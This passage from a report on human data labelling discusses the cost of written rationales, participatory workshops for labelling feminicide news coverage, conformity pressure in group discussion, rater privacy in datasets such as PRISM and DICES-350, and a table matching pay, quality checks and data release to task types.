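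Asking raters for a written reason with every label is expensive. At the *CrowdWorkSheets* pace, a label takes about 22 seconds. If a reason takes another 45, the cost per label would triple, and the budget for 64,000 labels would cover only about 21,000. Asking for a reason with every tenth label would still leave about 53,000. Zhang and colleagues collected reasons far more often than that, for 44 per cent of comparisons in the February 2026 version of their paper, up from an earlier 28 per cent.

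Payment should cover the time a rater spends writing a reason and should not depend on whether a reviewer finds that reason persuasive. If it does, the rater has to guess the reviewer's opinion instead of the majority's.

### Workshops

Raters can also help decide what the labels should be. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, invited activists, journalists and researchers to label news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The labels marked good reporting practices, such as giving the history of a perpetrator's violence, and bad ones, such as blaming the victim. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part.

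The project began with an unpaid online workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese. People worked in small groups, labelling articles individually and then discussing them. Two more workshops followed, one in Spanish with about 30 people and one in English with 14. Participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour session, and those who led discussions received $100. Afterwards, 28 people labelled more articles on their own. Each earned $40, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled at least five.

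The discussions changed the labels in ways that a vote on the original list could not have. Participants added a category for passive phrasing that excuses the perpetrator, which is common in Spanish-language reports, and persuaded the researchers to include photographs in the task. One group pointed out that mentioning "machete blows" carries a stigma in the Caribbean, which led to a change in the category for making people seem foreign or inferior. Another group found six problems in an article that the organisers had missed when they labelled it as an example.

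The participants disagreed about some things, such as whether reports should give the exact location of a crime, partly because legal practice differed between countries. Gao and colleagues gave up on a single set of labels for everyone and held separate workshops by language. They aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement good enough for a particular use and context. Consensus was easier to reach in the Spanish workshop, where most people came from Latin America, than in the English one, whose participants came from places as different as Nepal and Kenya.

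The resulting dataset was small. The 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 434 in total, counting an article once for each person who labelled it. Payments for that stage came to between $2.60 and $12 per labelled article. The two paid workshops cost at least another $2,600 or so, not counting the researchers' time. Reading an article and marking its faults is much more work than rating a tweet, but the method is still far too expensive for labelling thousands of items. It makes more sense as a way to design the labels before a larger group applies them.

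Discussion can also pressure people to agree. If the company put raters into random groups of four to discuss the joke, and 30 per cent of the pool found it offensive, 41 per cent of the groups would contain exactly one person who did. She might change her answer because the others told her something useful, or because she didn't want to argue with three people.

Gao and colleagues don't compare people's labels before and after the discussions, so their results can't show how often this happened. They note that their participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction, and that participants may have held back some criticism of the payments. A company could collect a private answer before the discussion and another afterwards, keep both, and ask anyone who switched to explain why. It could also put at least two members of a minority in the same group.

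### Objections to this approach

Quotas require somebody to decide which identities count. Aroyo and colleagues planned for four ethnic groups, but 13 of the 104 raters they kept were multiracial. They describe their categories as a simplification that made recruitment and analysis easier. PRISM's participants could describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, but the researchers still had to sort those descriptions into broad groups for analysis. Quotas ensure that certain groups are present, but much stable disagreement is personal, so even a filled quota can miss people whose views don't follow its categories.

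Publishing each rater's answers can reveal who the rater is. PRISM's recruitment study for Iceland had one participant, and the one for Luxembourg had two. The dataset links each rating to a detailed profile, and the conversations cover subjects such as religion, abortion and disputes at work. Kirk and colleagues removed names, checked for personal details, let people withdraw their data and banned attempts to identify participants, but they acknowledge that a risk remains. Broader categories give only limited protection. DICES-350 uses two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, and its 104 raters still average fewer than four people per combination.

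Written reasons increase the risk of exposure because people mention their own lives in them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) advises keeping each respondent's answers whenever licensing and privacy permit. Where privacy doesn't permit this, the company could publish the labels with each rater's region instead of country, and give the written reasons only to researchers who agree to conditions. Before they answer, raters should know which version the public will see, since someone who fears exposure has a reason to conform even if her pay is guaranteed.

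Fixed fees do not guarantee careful or sincere answers either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person gave identical replies to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, and sometimes as much as 90. The researchers had searched for large differences, so the number doesn't show how common they are. Kirk and colleagues suspect that some people may have rated an offensive model highly because it was more fun to argue with. A bonus for agreement would not fix that, but asking raters separately which reply was better and which was more entertaining might.

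### Matching the scheme to the task

In the table below, (E) marks advice based mainly on experiments or tests with real data, and (R) marks advice based mainly on reasoning.

| Kind of task | Reward | Check | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared answer, such as whether a blurred photograph shows a dog | Fair base pay plus a bonus for accuracy or agreement (E) | Scores from a model such as MACE (E); hidden items with known answers (R) | One label per item, with each rater's answers alongside (R) |
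| Contested judgement, such as whether a joke is offensive | The same time-based fee for every answer (R); a limit on labels per person (R) | No removal for low agreement alone (E); repeated and reversed questions, with occasional written reasons (R) | Rater-level labels (E), with broad group categories and restricted access to written reasons (R) |
| Mixture, such as what a joke says and whether it is offensive | A bonus for the factual part and a fixed fee for the judgement (R) | Factual questions tested on every group (R) | Facts and judgements in separate columns, with rater-level labels for the judgements (R) |
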